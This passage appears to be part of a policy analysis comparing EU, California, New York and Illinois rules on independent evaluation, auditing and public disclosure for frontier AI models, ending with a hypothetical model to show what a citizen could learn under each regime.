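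The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible, but a company could offer terms so unattractive that nobody would apply. The company must justify using either exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office at least has a chance to object.

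An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Financial dependence is probably narrower than financial ties, since a fee that makes up 2% of an evaluator's income hardly makes it dependent, though one that makes up half probably does. OpenAI's list of evaluators with no financial ties to it did not include Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, and whether they would qualify as independent may depend on how the AI Office distinguishes dependence from ties.

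The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods, whereas Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs unless the evaluators permit it.

The Code requires a company to include outside reports only as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This stops the company from taking over an evaluator's report, but it doesn't cancel a contract that already requires the company's approval before publication. An evaluator bound by terms like the ones OpenAI published in 2025 would gain no clear right to publish.

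The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A company must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. The company doesn't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

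The Code requires a company to make its evaluations reproducible, but the company can show this by giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. A result could then count as reproducible even if no independent researcher had the means to repeat it.

### Transparency reports in California and New York

The American laws rely more on publication than the EU's rules do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasted the public reports under California's SB 53 with the EU's disclosures to regulators. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the two states now require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

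A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Under the text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

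*Catastrophic risk* here covers only a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer could therefore leave an outside test of political bias or medical advice out of the report.

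The phrase about third-party evaluators requires little detail, even for the risks it covers. "Two outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks over three weeks" would probably satisfy it without naming either organisation. Anthropic's sentence about "external testing" in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 would show, on its own, that outsiders were involved, but not who they were or how much they did. Legislators could fix this with a small change that requires the evaluators' names and roles, or a reason for withholding them.

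Neither state requires developers to use outside evaluators. Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, and it must cover the use of third parties to assess those risks and test the safeguards. A developer could presumably write that it uses third parties only in exceptional cases.

But some promises in the framework are binding, because the developer must comply with it. If a company promised in its framework to name every outside evaluator in its system cards, it could break the law by leaving one out. Companies may respond by promising less. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, small sums for a company with revenue in the billions.

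The New York law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The exception would probably cover an honest mistake, such as naming the wrong model in a card, but might not cover describing a developer's own test as independent.

A developer can redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule for redactions, but a developer may rarely need to redact anything, because the law requires only summaries and a developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without noting the omission.

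### Illinois's annual audit

A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original bill also required outside auditors. Neither final law includes the audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

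Illinois then adopted the idea. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, made it the third state with such a law and the only one of the three to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must include:

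- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- a list of the personnel involved in the audit;
- any conflicts of interest those people have, and how the auditor manages conflicts;
- the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
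- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

This is the strongest naming rule in any of the new AI laws. Evidence from accounting suggests that a signature alone may not improve the work much, but the list of names would let readers look for conflicts of interest that the auditor had missed or left out.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay a fee, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from switching auditors the next year after a harsh report.

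The naming rule also covers auditors rather than the people who test models. The audit checks the developer's compliance, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed its framework even if its virology test was badly designed. For the organisations that test the model, Illinois uses the same phrase as New York, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a reader could learn who the auditors were without learning who tested the model.

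The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report on the same grounds as in New York, which do not include privacy or harassment. Most auditors' names should therefore stay visible, unless publishing a name would break another law or endanger public safety. The developer initially decides what to redact, and the attorney general would have to sue to seek a penalty for excessive redactions.

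Illinois law doesn't guarantee state officials an unredacted report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and can still apply the permitted redactions if they ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down.

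Illinois also requires developers to provide the summaries about risk assessments and outside evaluators in a machine-readable format. This could help projects such as Evaluation Cards, unless the summary contains only a sentence about "external testing".

### California's auditor registry

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without joining it. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures how well a model can plan a cyberattack may not need to register.

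The state will publish a registry with each auditor's business name, contact details, registration number, certifications and procedures, along with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. This is more than most system cards disclose about an evaluator's qualifications. But the registry need not name individual auditors or list a firm's clients.

Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company. It must cover the scope, the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that it followed the law. An "AI auditor" can be a partnership or a corporation, so the signature need not identify the person who led the work. Auditors must display their registration numbers on advertisements but don't have to include them on reports. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the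 report or send it to the state.

The law includes some protection against conflicts of interest. An auditor can't assess its own work, and a firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. The people doing an audit can't negotiate for a job with the company until they have finished. An earlier version would have banned them from working there for a further 12 months, but as enacted, an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply for a job there immediately. The public couldn't easily spot this, because the registry need not include the auditor's name.

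Registered accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own professional standards. That avoids duplication, although standards written for accounting may not fit an audit of AI safeguards well. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until January 2028 to develop the criteria. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary, and under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO.

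Each IVO must report annually to the state agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on relevant changes to its funding or governance. The report doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any model. The funding disclosure could still be useful because it would show whether an IVO had become more dependent on the companies it assesses.

The designation may also carry less legal weight than its supporters once wanted. An early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its product, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law makes an audit under the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The final version is safer, since a developer could otherwise have used an outside evaluator's name as a partial defense against claims by people its model had harmed.

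### Older rules on naming auditors

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, shows that a regulator can routinely collect auditors' names. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The European Commission's template for the audit report has fields for each audit team member's personal name, organisation, professional email address and work on the audit.

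The platform must publish the report but may remove confidential information or details that would create serious security problems. It must then send the complete report to the Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for the removals. This is better than Illinois's arrangement because officials can compare the two versions and judge whether the platform removed too much.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report to certify the results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, whose recommendations led to the much narrower SB 53. Illinois's signature rule is very close to the one he vetoed, and Illinois also requires a list of audit personnel.

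### What a citizen could learn about one model

When a company discloses information to a regulator, officials can question it about material the public never sees, and can sometimes impose a penalty. Publication lets outside researchers find mistakes that officials have missed.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier example, in Europe and the United States in June 2029. The company has signed the EU code, and the rules haven't changed. It asked the same small non-profit to test Larch, and the results were the same. Larch scored 65% with safeguards off, compared with the biologists' 48%, and an attack on the safeguards succeeded after five hours. An auditing firm checks the company's compliance each year.

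| Regime | What a citizen is entitled to see | What officials also receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A high-level summary, if the Code requires one for Larch | The scores, the method, sample answers and the non-profit's report, if available |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Summaries of the risk assessment, its results and the extent of outsiders' involvement | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
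| Illinois SB 315 | The same summaries and, later, the redacted audit with the auditors' names | Summaries of internal risks, but no guaranteed unredacted audit |
| California AB 1405 | The auditing firm's registry entry, if it conducts covered audits | Nothing about Larch as a matter of course |
| California SB 813 | Nothing about Larch | The non-profit's own annual report, if it has become an IVO |

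In New York, the company could write: "An outside organisation tested the model for biological risks. We concluded that the risk was low with our safeguards in place." That may well meet the summary requirement, but the citizen wouldn't learn the non-profit's name, the 65%, or that someone had beaten the safeguards in an afternoon. Leaving out the successful attack might count as misleading, but someone outside the company would first have to find out about the attack.

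The AI Office would have the score, the comparison with biologists and perhaps the non-profit's full account, and could ask the company why it considered the risk acceptable. The citizen wouldn't see that exchange. In Illinois, the citizen could look up the lead auditor and check whether they had worked for the company, but the audit might appear months after the release and wouldn't have to include the non-profit's findings.

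A journalist who wanted to know who obtained the 65% would therefore have to get the name from the company or hope that the non-profit came forward. None of these rules gives the non-profit a right to publish if its contract requires the company's approval.
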